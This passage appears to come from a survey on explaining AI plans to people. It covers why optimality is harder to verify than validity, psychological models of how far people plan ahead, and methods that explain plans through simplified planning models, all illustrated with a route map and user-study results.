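In her mental model the lowest cost is 6, so the method has to correct her belief about H-G before the robot's route counts as optimal. But suppose she never considers routes with more than three roads. The robot's route then already has the lowest cost among those she considers, and she would accept it without being told anything. If there were ten routes that she never considers, each containing a different road whose cost she underestimates to the same extent, the smallest complete explanation would have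 ten corrections that she doesn't need.

The mismatch is worse if she does have a question. An observer who looks one step ahead on this map still expects the robot to go to A, because the first road there costs only 1. If she asks "Why this route?", the method will give her the cost of H-G, which is unrelated to what puzzles her.

The correction still has some value, because she will have the right cost for the fourth route if she later notices it. Whether it is worth her attention now depends on how likely she is to search further, and the method cannot represent that likelihood.

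An observer can refute a robot's claim that no route exists by finding one that works, but she can confirm it by trying routes only if she tries them all. Suppose a flood closes all three roads into G on the original map, and the robot reports that it cannot get there. The observer tries the routes through A and D and finds both blocked. If she stops there, she still doesn't know whether the robot is right, because both attempts would have failed even if C-G were open.

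On this map a third attempt is enough. In other planning tasks, the number of possible states can double with each additional true-or-false fact, so 30 such facts allow 1,073,741,824 states. Chakraborti and colleagues write that people's limited powers of inference matter especially when a task has no solution. Researchers can produce certificates of unsolvability that describe all the states the system could reach, none of which meets the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues consider these certificates useful to people who build planners and planning models, but not as something for end users to read.

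The observer of the flooded map could have ruled out all the routes at once by noticing that every road into G is closed. Not every task has such a feature, and even when one does, the observer has to find it or have someone point it out.

### Why it is easier to check a plan than to check that nothing beats it

S-B-C-G is optimal if it works and no plan costs less than 8. An observer who wants to verify this has to check both conditions, and the two checks differ greatly in difficulty.

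The observer can check that the plan works by following it one action at a time. For the robot's route, she follows three actions and adds 4, 2 and 2. This check takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task and the plan. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) gives this result for tasks in which the outcome of every action is certain, before turning to the harder case of uncertain outcomes.

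Ruling out a better plan, however, is computationally hard. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that classical planning, the standard form with a list of facts and actions whose effects are certain, is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, researchers believe, much harder problems too. Deciding whether a task has a plan within a given cost is also PSPACE-complete (*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, 2024). Showing that no lower-cost plan exists means establishing that the answer to this question is "no", which is just as hard as establishing "yes" because an algorithm that decides the question with polynomial memory can give either answer. Lin,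 Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, treat checking a given plan's optimality as a separate problem and discuss the same connection.

This is consistent with the fact that looking for a plan shorter than one already written out is only NP-complete. If every action costs the same, a better plan has to be shorter than the written one, so anyone who found it could write it down as evidence. If costs differ, a better plan can be too long to write down.

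In an invented example, a warehouse robot faces a task described by 30 true-or-false facts, which allow at most 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) states. The robot can call a technician, who will complete the task in one step at a cost of 2³⁰, while every other action costs 1. A plan without detours visits each state at most once, so if the robot can do the job alone, it can do it for less than the technician costs. Calling the technician is therefore optimal exactly when the robot cannot complete the task alone. The observer can easily see that this one-step plan works, but to check that it is optimal, they have to find out whether any other plan exists.

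The result limits explanations as well as planners. Suppose a system could give every optimal plan a short written proof of its optimality that a person could check in polynomial time. Verifying optimality would then be in NP, because the proof would serve as evidence for a "yes" answer. Since the problem is PSPACE-complete, NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few researchers expect. Unless the two classes are equal, no method can produce a short, easily checked written proof for every optimal plan.

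This applies to the worst case, and many tasks are easier. Sarwar notes that deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time if no action makes a fact false or requires one to be false. A short argument may also be enough to settle a particular task, such as pointing out the closed roads around G.

Complexity classes are also a poor guide to where a person will give up. A computer can easily find the best order for the van's ten stops, but a passenger who compared all 3,628,800 orders at one per second would need six weeks without a break. People run out of time and memory on tasks that a planner solves at once, so the inferential gap can exist even when the task is easy for machines.

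### When the planner cannot find the best plan either

So far the planner has always had the optimal plan, which Krarup and colleagues argue is also often unrealistic. They work with temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, and numeric planning, in which quantities such as fuel rise and fall. Optimal planning for such problems is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. They call it "troublesome" to assume that plans must be optimal to support explanation.

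Model reconciliation has to find an optimal plan in the system's model, and then the lowest cost of any plan in each corrected model it examines. In these domains, a planner may be unable to do either. Krarup and colleagues therefore attribute questions about plans to limits in the reasoning of the user *or* the planner, and their approach does not assume that either one plans optimally.

The guarantee derived above requires a proof that π is optimal. If π is only the best plan the planner found in the time available, the observer may think of a better one, and her objection will be valid. Krarup and colleagues expect this to happen with domain experts, who may challenge a decision because they see how to improve it. A system that attributed every objection to a false belief or a failure to search would be wrong about these experts.

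Sarwar makes the same criticism for hybrid systems. He questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for these systems. Even whether any plan exists is undecidable in general. When a planner returns nothing, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the task is impossible or the planner failed to find a plan that exists.

A time limit can cause the same ambiguity. In the experiments by Krarup and colleagues, the planner found no solution within the time limit for 86 of the 840 constrained problems, and the researchers thought it infeasible to check whether solutions existed. If a user had asked a question corresponding to one of these problems, the honest reply would have been "I found no such plan", which is a weaker claim than "no such plan exists".

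Some planning problems outside classical planning are decidable, however. According to Sarwar, whether a temporal task has a plan is decidable if no action can overlap with another instance of itself, and the problem is then PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. The problem is also decidable if time advances in discrete steps, although solving it may then require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the task. These results concern whether a plan exists, not which plan is best, but they narrow Krarup and colleagues' general claim about temporal planning.

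For hybrid systems, Sarwar proposes to show that no plan exists by using bounded reachability analysis, which examines everything the system could do up to a set limit. If the analysis finds no way to reach the goal, the observer can be told that no plan exists within that limit, though a longer plan may still exist.

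## How far ahead do people plan, and how can their limits be modelled?

The planning limits of the one-step observer and the others on the route map are made up. To predict what will puzzle a real person, a system needs a better model of how that person plans. Psychologists have built several such models from experiments with mazes, board games and sequences of small gains and losses.

Research on explaining plans has mostly used coarser descriptions. The taxonomy of interpretable behaviour by Chakraborti and colleagues classes the observer's computational type as sound, satisficing, optimal or complete, and this determines which plans make sense to her. Behaviour is explicable if the steps she has seen so far could begin a plan that reaches the goal by her standard. For an optimal observer, that plan must be optimal. The taxonomy does not specify the standard for the other types. In planning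 research, a sound reasoner usually means one that accepts only plans that work, a complete reasoner finds a plan whenever one exists, and "satisficing" has roughly Simon's meaning.

These labels give little information about how much the observer searches. For example, the taxonomy classes a study of noisily rational people as "satisficing", although such people do not stop at the first acceptable plan. Chakraborti and colleagues had noted that there was little work on the observer's computing ability. They suggest that for a robot's physical movements it may be enough to assume that people expect one of the few best paths, but they find it less clear what to assume about tasks with many interacting choices.

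### Stopping at a good enough plan

A satisficing observer's expectations depend on the cost she will accept and the order in which she considers routes. Suppose she accepts any route that costs 10 or less and looks at the road to A first. She stops there and expects S-A-G. If the robot takes S-B-C-G instead, she may be surprised, but she won't object, because its cost of 8 is also acceptable to her. If she accepts only routes that cost 7 or less, no route satisfies her, and she will object even to the best plan.

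People seem to decide when to stop planning partly by comparing their best plan with the alternatives. In one set of experiments, participants planned a short route through a network in which each location's gain or loss was hidden until they clicked on it, and each click made them wait three seconds. They were more likely to stop clicking once they had found a route with a high total, as satisficing predicts, but how far that route was ahead of the second-best had a larger effect. Someone who plans this way will stop earlier when one plan is clearly better than the rest than when several are close.

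### Choosing noisily

The noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, puts the idea of a noisily rational observer into a formula. If c(r) is the cost of route r, the probability that she chooses it is

P(r) = exp(−β c(r)) / Σ exp(−β c(r′)),

where the sum covers every available route r′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly cost affects her choice. On the route map, with costs of 10, 10 and 8, the model gives these probabilities:

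| β | S-A-G | S-D-G | S-B-C-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

With β = 1, each of the two worse routes has exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 times the weight of the best route, so the best route's probability is 1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.135) ≈ 0.79. With β = 0.1, each worse route has about 0.82 times the best route's weight, and the best route's probability falls to about 0.38. A system can use these probabilities to model what the observer expects the robot to do.

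The formula needs the cost of every route. In the model, an observer with β = 0.1 expects the wrong route 62% of the time but still knows all three totals, including the 8 that the one-step observer never works out. For the van with ten stops, the sum would have a term for every possible order. The probabilities also depend on the number of alternatives, whether or not anybody would think of them. If the map had a hundred routes costing 10 instead of two, the probability of the best route at β = 1 would drop from 0.79 to 0.07.

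Noise therefore produces different mistakes from limited search. Suppose the two roads after B cost 0.5 each, so that the robot's route costs only 5. The noisy observer with β = 1 now assigns that route a probability of 0.99, because she rarely misses a large difference in cost. The one-step observer still expects the robot to go to A, because she doesn't look at the roads after B.

### Giving up after a loss

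*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) compared noisy choice with several kinds of limited search. The 46 participants learned to move between six locations on a screen. Two buttons led from each location to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed sum of money. Each round started at a random location, and participants tried to finish with as much money as possible. They had to make between two and eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences.

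A model that evaluated every sequence to the end and then chose with some randomness predicted 77% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing between the two buttons. People were clearly planning ahead, but the best model predicted 91%. In that model, a person can stop searching at any step and is more likely to stop just after a large loss. She treats everything beyond that point as worth nothing, so she tends to miss a big gain that follows a big loss. Huys and colleagues call this pruning. They estimated that 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere.

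Pruning accounts for only part of the improvement from 77% to 91%, because the best model also includes an attraction to places that had paid off in the past. With one move left, participants went to one such place about 40% of the time, although this move lost them 20 pence and the other button would have won them 20.

The experiment also tested whether people prune less when pruning could lose them money. The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, and the largest gain was always 140 pence. In the 140 group, participants could always do equally well by avoiding the large loss. In the other two groups, avoiding it could cost them money, but there was no sign that these groups pruned less. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a strategy. Participants disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked gains, but the evidence for pruning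 remained after the models allowed for this.

The position of the loss also mattered. Participants would accept a large loss at the start of a three-move problem to reach the gain that followed, but they tended to avoid the same moves when these were the last three of a five-move problem.

An observer who prunes should have trouble with plans that accept a setback for a later gain. The route map tests this poorly because every road on it adds cost. If she stops evaluating a route after the first road to B or D and counts the remaining roads as zero, those routes seem to cost 4 and 6 while S-A-G costs 10, so she expects the robot's first move. A designer who borrows the pruning model from an experiment with gains and losses therefore has to check what counting the unexamined steps as zero implies in the new task.

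### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A depth-limited observer examines every sequence up to a certain length and no further. This model, too, needs a rule for what lies past the limit. If she ignores later costs, then with a depth of one she is the one-step observer, who expects the road to A. With a depth of two she compares 10 for S-A-G, 10 for S-D-G and 6 for the unfinished S-B-C, so she correctly expects the robot to go to B but underestimates the cost by 2. She needs a depth of three to get both right. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit the total amount of search instead of its depth.)

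The best recent evidence suggests that people plan about one step ahead in an unfamiliar task. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play a selection of 40 new board games and tic-tac-toe against each other, once each. Their main model looks one move ahead, scores each resulting position by the player's own progress and how far it blocks the opponent, and chooses a move with some randomness. In 37 of the 41 games, this model explained people's moves better than either random play or a model that searches about five moves ahead, although deeper models did about as well towards the end of a game.

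In another of their experiments, which is closer to the observer's situation, a new group of 314 people watched recordings of these games that stopped partway through and indicated where the player should move next. Across 249 positions, the one-step model again matched people's answers best. The deep-search model did worse on average than assuming every move is equally likely. It often assigned most of the probability to a few strong moves that beginners find counterintuitive.

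This is a problem for model reconciliation, which uses an optimal planner to predict what the observer expects. In an unfamiliar task, that prediction could be worse than no prediction at all. Two features of the experiment make this conclusion less certain. First, the deep-search model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth may not be the only reason it did badly. However, when 238 people judged the likely outcomes of games they had never played, Collins and colleagues found that deepening the model's search alone made it fit those judgements less well. Second, the participants were watching other beginners, and someone watching a machine she knows is a good planner might expect cleverer moves.

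People plan further ahead with practice. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Its model of human play explores the most promising continuations first, drops weak ones, adds noise to its evaluations and sometimes overlooks a feature of the position. The model correctly predicted about 41% of moves in games between 40 human players.

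Thirty other people played against computers over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also increased, and oversights became rarer, among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned more deeply with the longer limits but played no better, possibly because they also missed more features.

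The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead. These moves alternate between the two players, so only two or three are the person's own, and the estimate conflicts less with the one-step result than it seems to. van Opheusden and colleagues also warn that their figure exceeds earlier estimates and what players report. The later moves in such a plan are vague, and the estimate falls if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its choice. The increase in depth with practice is more trustworthy than the number itself, because it holds under different versions of the model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the model as informative but open to refinement.

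Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts search further or recognise more. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. The study's results are consistent with both views, because the stronger players were also better at reconstructing the features that matter in a position. Quicker recognition may leave them more time to search. If so, an observer who has learned what to look for in a delivery round could follow a longer plan than a newcomer, even if the two reason equally fast in general.

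Search depth can also vary within one person. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* treats depth as something that people adjust to the problem. In the experiments with hidden rewards, participants' search depended on where large gains and losses could occur. If these could occur only on the first step of each path, participants tended to check all the first steps. If they could occur only on the last step, participants followed a path to its end, or started at the ends and worked backwards when the rules allowed it. Even when the order of checking made no difference to the result, they preferred to start from their current position. A depth measured on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of how deeply the same person will search on another.

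### Planning with some details left out

Depth limits and pruning both assume that a person has the whole task in mind and explores only part of what could happen. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people first simplify the task and then plan in the simplified version, which they call a construal. A good construal c has a high value of

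V(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|.

Here U measures how well the plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of details the person keeps in mind. Each extra detail adds a penalty, so it is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than that penalty.

Suppose that roadworks account for 8 of the 9 units that A-G costs and for 1 of the 4 units that D-G costs. The observer has seen both sets of roadworks and can take either, both or neither into account when she plans:

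| Roadworks she considers | Route she plans | Real cost | Details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | S-A-G | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| A-G only | S-B-C-G | 8 | 1 | −9 |
| D-G only | S-A-G | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| Both | S-B-C-G | 8 | 2 | −10 |

Her best option is to remember only the roadworks on A-G. But if each detail she kept in mind lowered the score by 3 instead of 1, "A-G only" would drop to −11, while "neither" would still score −10. It would then be reasonable for her to ignore the one fact that explains the robot's choice.

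The roadworks on A-G matter even though the robot never uses that road. Ho and colleagues used the same idea to design some of their mazes, where an obstacle far from the best path still mattered for finding it. In their first experiment, 161 people navigated 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles that were worth considering according to the model. In the specially designed mazes, 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been present, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

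People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or passed it. To test this, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had 80 others follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along somebody else's route. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after accounting for both groups' answers. It also predicted which obstacles people chose to uncover when they could reveal them only one at a time with the mouse.

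The strongest rival explanation is that people search through possible routes and remember whatever they come across. Ho and colleagues statistically compared their model with ten other predictors, several taken from search methods. On all nine measures, removing their model worsened the fit the most or second most. This suggests that people do select details, but it doesn't rule out that they also do a limited search.

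The model does not explain how people find a good construal. The researchers' program solved each maze 128 times, once for every subset of its obstacles. That is much more work than solving the full maze once, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that people do this. Their basic model also assumes that people plan perfectly once they have simplified the task, which is doubtful for tasks much larger than these mazes.

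*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies this approach to driving, where someone about to overtake may think about the car in front and forget the one in the passing lane. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models a different simplification, in which people divide a task at intermediate goals that make the remaining planning easier. Its predictions matched the goals people chose in a large experiment. An observer who thinks this way might judge a robot by whether it is heading for the next intermediate goal, regardless of how efficient the whole route is.

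### Which observers will be puzzled?

The models differ in what they predict when the robot takes S-B-C-G:

| Observer | What she expects | Her reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cost of 10 or less, looks at A first | S-A-G | Finds the route good enough |
| Looks one step ahead | A first move to A | Puzzled at once |
| Looks two steps ahead, ignores later costs | A first move to B | Not puzzled, but thinks the route costs 6 |
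| Noisy, β = 1 | S-B-C-G, with probability 0.79 | Usually unsurprised |
| Noisy, β = 0.1 | No route strongly | Mildly surprised by any route |
| Leaves out the roadworks on A-G | S-A-G, at a cost of 2 | Thinks the robot is wasting 6 |

No single model fits best in every setting. Some noise seems necessary, since the best-fitting models of Huys and colleagues, van Opheusden and colleagues, and Collins and colleagues all include it. But in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, a noisy model with a complete search fitted clearly worse than a noisy model that could break off its search. If a designer knows only that the task is new to the observer, noisy choice with one step of look-ahead is a reasonable starting point. That would probably be too shallow for someone experienced at the task. If the task is short but full of detail, as the mazes were, the details the observer leaves out may matter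 more than how far ahead she searches.

In all these experiments, people planned their own moves or predicted those of other people. Nobody had to judge a planner's finished plan, which is a different task because the observer sees at least one possibility that she might never have thought of. The one-step observer could add up the cost of the robot's route as soon as she saw it, but she would still need a reason to do the same for the route she had expected.

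The observer who leaves out the roadworks would ask "Why not through A?", as the one-step observer would, and she too has correct beliefs. But she may have already added up a total for S-A-G, and she needs to be reminded of the roadworks she saw and left out. Her expectations are the same as if she had never heard of the roadworks, so a system could easily conclude from her question alone that she has a false belief.

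## How can a plan be explained with a simpler model?

People cope with large tasks by planning in a simplified version, which sometimes leaves out an important detail. A system with the full planning model can choose the simplification for an observer, giving her a smaller model that still contains the answer to her question. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati have worked on this approach since 2018, first for observers who know a task only in outline, then for tasks with no solution, and later as a general framework.

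### Matching the observer's level of detail

*Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) is about an observer whose mental model is correct but lacks some of the facts in the system's model. A missing fact is absent from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. In the paper's example, a Mars rover has to collect a rock sample. Sampling requires a battery charge above 75%, so the rover first drives to its lander to recharge. An observer whose model doesn't include the battery asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock.

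The rover does not know which facts her model lacks, but it can work from her foil:

1. List the models she might have, from the most detailed to the coarsest, and keep those in which her foil works.
2. Take the coarsest of these.
3. Find the smallest set of missing facts that makes the foil fail when added.

Deleting facts in this way can remove obstacles but never adds any. A foil that fails in a coarse model therefore fails in every more detailed one, including the observer's own model after she hears the explanation. Here, telling her about the 75% requirement is enough. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) adds an engineer who asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and recharge there from its solar cells. Her foil already accounts for the battery, so the rover tells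 her that its solar panels are not active.

Finding the smallest set of facts is NP-complete when there are many foils, but Sreedharan and colleagues found that a quick approximate method did nearly as well as an exact one. In one test domain, with four foils to refute, its explanations were about 1.4% longer than the shortest possible and took about 68% less time to find. In the rover domain, refuting one foil took 3.6 statements on average, while describing every fact the observer might lack would have taken about 169.

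According to the 2021 article, the coarse mental model represents the limits of both the observer's information and her reasoning. The rover's first observer only lacks information, but the article shows that the explanation also refutes the foil if she had false beliefs, provided that she accepts what it says about the facts it mentions. By the same logic, it should work for somebody who knew about the battery but forgot to allow for it, like the observer who leaves the roadworks on A-G out of her planning. The disadvantage is that the system may describe every use of a fact to somebody who already knows most of those uses.

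The observer still has to check a plan, but only the one she named, and she can follow it until a step fails. If that plan works but costs more than the system's, the method looks for facts that reveal the extra cost, and she has to add up the total herself.

To test whether less detail makes explanations easier to use, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 28 students to play a puzzle game in which a character has to turn on a switch before pushing a box to a target. Nobody told the players what the actions required. When players tried something impossible, one group saw the full rules and state of the game, while the other saw a version reduced mainly to the facts behind their mistakes so far. The group that saw the reduced version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the other group, and reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire (8.4 compared with 10.1).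 Most of the difference in workload came from mental demand.

These results are in the expected direction, but the article reports no significance test, and each group had only 14 people. The players were also learning the rules as they played, and the study doesn't separate the messages' effect on learning from any effect on planning. It shows at most that people learn rules faster from shorter messages.

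### Naming a step that cannot be reached

If a task has no solution, the observer may have no single foil for the system to refute. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) instead look for a landmark (a subgoal that every solution must achieve) that the system cannot achieve. In their example, a woman orders a taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking service replies that this is impossible and suggests two taxis. Any plan that puts four people in one taxi must at some point have three people in it. A new city regulation allows only two, so the service can tell her about that limit without discussing routes or drivers.

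The method first finds the coarsest model in which the task is still impossible. It cannot extract necessary subgoals from that model, because the task has no plans there. It therefore moves to a slightly coarser model where the task is possible and finds the subgoals that all plans in that model share. Finally, it returns to the more detailed model and reports the first of these subgoals that cannot be reached.

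For example, in a model without rocks, a rover on a grid may be able to reach its goal, but only by passing through one particular square. If rocks actually cut off that square, the rover can tell the observer where they are and that it cannot reach the square. She then has a shorter problem to think about than the whole journey.

The last step has to test the subgoals in order. Suppose a van must stop at a depot and then visit a customer, but has fuel for only one of the two trips. Testing each subgoal separately would reveal no problem, because the van can reach either place if it goes there first. The observer needs to know that the van can't reach the customer after stopping at the depot.

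On the route map with all three roads into G flooded, the first step provides most of the explanation. The coarsest model in which the robot cannot reach G contains only the goal and three other facts, one for each closed road. It omits the robot's position. If the model left out any of the three closures, that road would seem usable and the task would become possible. The method therefore finds an argument that an observer could easily miss when she tries the routes one by one. The second and third steps add little, because the robot can reach A, C and D, and the first subgoal it cannot reach is G itself.

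The same method can answer questions about a solvable task. If the observer asks why the plan lacks some feature, the system can add that feature as a requirement. If the task then has no solution, the system looks for the first subgoal that the requirement makes unreachable.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies the idea to systems with continuously changing quantities. Its method looks for waypoints that any solution would have to pass through and reports the first infeasible one. Sarwar, whose 2026 work includes this research as a chapter, credits Sreedharan and colleagues with the underlying idea but describes explaining unsolvable tasks as a largely open and understudied problem.

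### What a simpler model has to preserve

*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) brings these methods and several others into one framework. The framework allows actions to have uncertain outcomes, so a solution is a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state that might arise. The cost of a policy is its average cost over all possible outcomes.

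The framework first turns the observer's question into an *explanatory criterion*, which is a limit on cost or on the probability of success that rules out her alternatives. The criterion takes one of three forms:

- No policy costs less than a given amount.
- No policy has any chance of reaching the goal.
- No policy has more than a given chance of reaching the goal.

If the observer asks why the robot can't find a lower-cost route from S to G, the criterion is that no plan costs less than 8.

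Next comes the observer's reasoning effort. Comp_H(M, κ) is the time she needs to establish whether the criterion κ (kappa) holds in model M, and it is infinite if she cannot do so at all. The system has a corresponding function, and Sreedharan and colleagues define an inferential gap as any difference between the two. A transformation T, which turns one model into another, is a simplification if

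Comp_H(T(M), κ) < Comp_H(M, κ).

This is an important change from model reconciliation, where message length was the only measure of difficulty. Nobody knows how to calculate Comp_H, so Sreedharan and colleagues list four possible stand-ins: psychological models of limited reasoning, a function learned from data about people, computational effort, and experiments that show which simplifications people find useful. They use the last two because they know of no psychological model or learned function that would fit directly. The models of how far people look ahead would also need more work to fit, since they predict which moves people choose rather than how long people take to verify a limit.

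The computing effort needed to solve a model is easy to measure but could be misleading, because a model that a program solves in a fraction of a second may still be too hard for the observer, as with the van's ten stops.

A simplification also has to be sound, meaning that if the criterion holds in the simplified model, it holds in the original. Suppose S-B costs 4, including a toll of 2, and a simplified model leaves tolls out. The robot's route costs 6 in that model, and the other two still cost 10. Putting the toll back can't lower the cost of any route, so if the simplified task can't be done for less than 6, neither can the original. The simplified model is therefore enough to show an observer why the robot can't get to G for 5.

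Soundness does not hold in the other direction. The original task cannot be done for less than 8, but the simplified one can. If the observer asks why the robot can't get there for 7, the simplified model cannot explain why, so the system has to mention the toll.

Writing best(M) for the lowest cost of any policy in M, and P(M) for the highest probability of reaching the goal, all the simplifications in the framework satisfy

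best(T(M)) ≤ best(M) and P(T(M)) ≥ P(M).

The simpler models used to explain a plan make the task look easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If a plan is still too expensive or unlikely to succeed in the simpler model, it must be in the original model too.

This means the observer will never be told of a limit that does not exist, but she can still miss a real one. From the toll-free map, for example, she could conclude that the robot will arrive at a cost of 6. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore require the system to tell her that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the original. They considered stricter rules, such as making the two models share the same actions or states, but thought these too restrictive when the observer and the system use different vocabularies.

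### Four simplifications and a missing whisk

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the framework with a household robot chef. The user asks for a cake, the robot says it can't bake one, and the user asks why. The reason is that mixing the batter requires a whisk, which the robot doesn't have. But the robot's planning model also describes how its arm can move and how often it slips, and the user would have to work through all of that to verify that no policy can produce a cake.

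The first simplification drops facts. The robot can leave out everything about the movement of its arm, as well as small details of the recipe. In the full model, mixing produces plain batter with probability 1/2, batter with bubbles with probability 1/4, and no batter with probability 1/4. Without the fact about bubbles, the first two outcomes are identical, so they merge into one outcome, batter, with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the merged outcomes have different costs, the new outcome takes the lower cost, which keeps the simplification sound.

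The second removes chance. It replaces each uncertain action with several certain ones, one for each possible outcome, so the robot can choose which outcome it gets. One version of mixing always produces plain batter, and another always produces batter with bubbles. Both still require a whisk, so the robot cannot bake a cake even with perfect luck. This works for questions about cost or impossible tasks. It can't explain why the chance of success is at most 3/4, because in a model without chance the best policy either always succeeds or always fails.

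The third replaces the goal with a necessary subgoal. There is no cake without batter, so the robot can explain why it cannot make batter and say nothing about baking. Every run that ends with a cake passes through a state with batter, and no action has a negative cost, so

best(batter) ≤ best(cake) and P(batter) ≥ P(cake).

For example, if the robot had a whisk, made batter with probability 3/4 and then turned batter into a cake with probability 4/5, its chance of a cake would be 3/5. Sreedharan and colleagues reverse the inequality for probability in both the definition and the formal result, but their proof supports the version here. The direction matters because "no batter, so no cake" is valid only if a cake cannot be more likely than batter.

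The fourth, local approximation, keeps only the part of the model that bears on the question. For example, the robot can use an industrial mixer only in a cake factory, which it can't reach from the house, so that action is irrelevant. A program can find many such actions quickly by assuming that facts never become false once they are true. If an action's preconditions can't be met even under that assumption, the program can safely delete the action.

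After all four, the user has to consider little more than the mixing action and its requirement for a whisk. The robot adds an explanatory witness, here a sample run that fails at the mixing step.

This example does not isolate the inferential gap, because the user may not know that there is no whisk. In that case, "I don't have a whisk" is a complete explanation, and model reconciliation could supply it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the user starts with no information about the system's model, so their explanations both provide missing facts and reduce the reasoning required. They leave adapting explanations to what the user already knows for future work.

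### Finding the simplest model that still answers

Trying every sequence of simplifications would find the one that leaves the observer with the least to do, but the number of sequences grows exponentially, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore propose a search that gives priority to dropping facts. It starts with a model that contains only the facts in the goal and adds as few others as it can to make the criterion hold. It then tries removing chance, replacing the goal, and removing irrelevant actions, and keeps each change that leaves the criterion true.

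The route map shows how the first stage works. The model has six facts, one for each place the robot can be. Suppose the observer asks why no route costs less than 8. The search starts with only one of these facts, "the robot is at G". No road then requires the robot to be anywhere in particular, so the robot can take the last road from C immediately, at a cost of 2.

| Places kept besides G | Cheapest way to reach G | Cost |
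|---|---|---|
| None | C-G | 2 |
| C | B-C-G or D-G | 4 |
| B and C | D-G | 4 |
| C and D | B-C-G | 4 |
| B, C and D | S-B-C-G | 8 |

No smaller set of places gives a lowest cost of 8. The final model includes neither S nor A. The road from A to G alone costs 9, more than the robot's entire route, so the route to A and its cost don't matter.

This helps the observer who looks one step ahead and asks "Why not through A?", since model reconciliation gives her no new information. If the system restricts the model to the route she named, it can drop every fact except the goal and show her that the last road alone costs 9, so she doesn't have to add anything up.

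The amount of detail depends on the question as well as the task. Keeping C would be enough to show that no route costs less than 4.

### Do simpler models help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people online and divided them into six groups of 30. Participants read a dialogue in which a system estimates how long a journey to board a flight will take, and a user asks why it can't be done in an hour. The answer consisted of a planning model in plain English and one sample journey. One group received a model with all four simplifications, another received the full model, and each of the other four groups received a model that lacked one of the simplifications.

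The task has 11 actions, four of them with uncertain outcomes. The simplified version covers only getting to the terminal and assumes that everything goes well. A traveler who starts at home with one travel voucher needs 105 minutes, according to the published travel times: 15 to walk to the station, 25 to catch a train, 50 on the express and 15 on the shuttle. A taxi into town would be quicker, but it uses up the voucher that the shuttle requires. Since she can't reach the terminal in an hour, she can't board the flight in an hour either.

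Participants then had to say how the traveller could speed up the journey. Two of the five options were right, and the researchers marked participants correct if they chose at least one. They excluded people who ran out of time after 15 minutes or failed a question about the instructions.

| Version | Length (characters) | People kept | Correct | Mean time if correct (seconds) | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
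| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 238 | 85% |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 281 | 81% |
| No local approximation | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 370 | 81% |
| Original goal kept | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 249 | 67% |
| No facts dropped | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 300 | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 394 | 90% |

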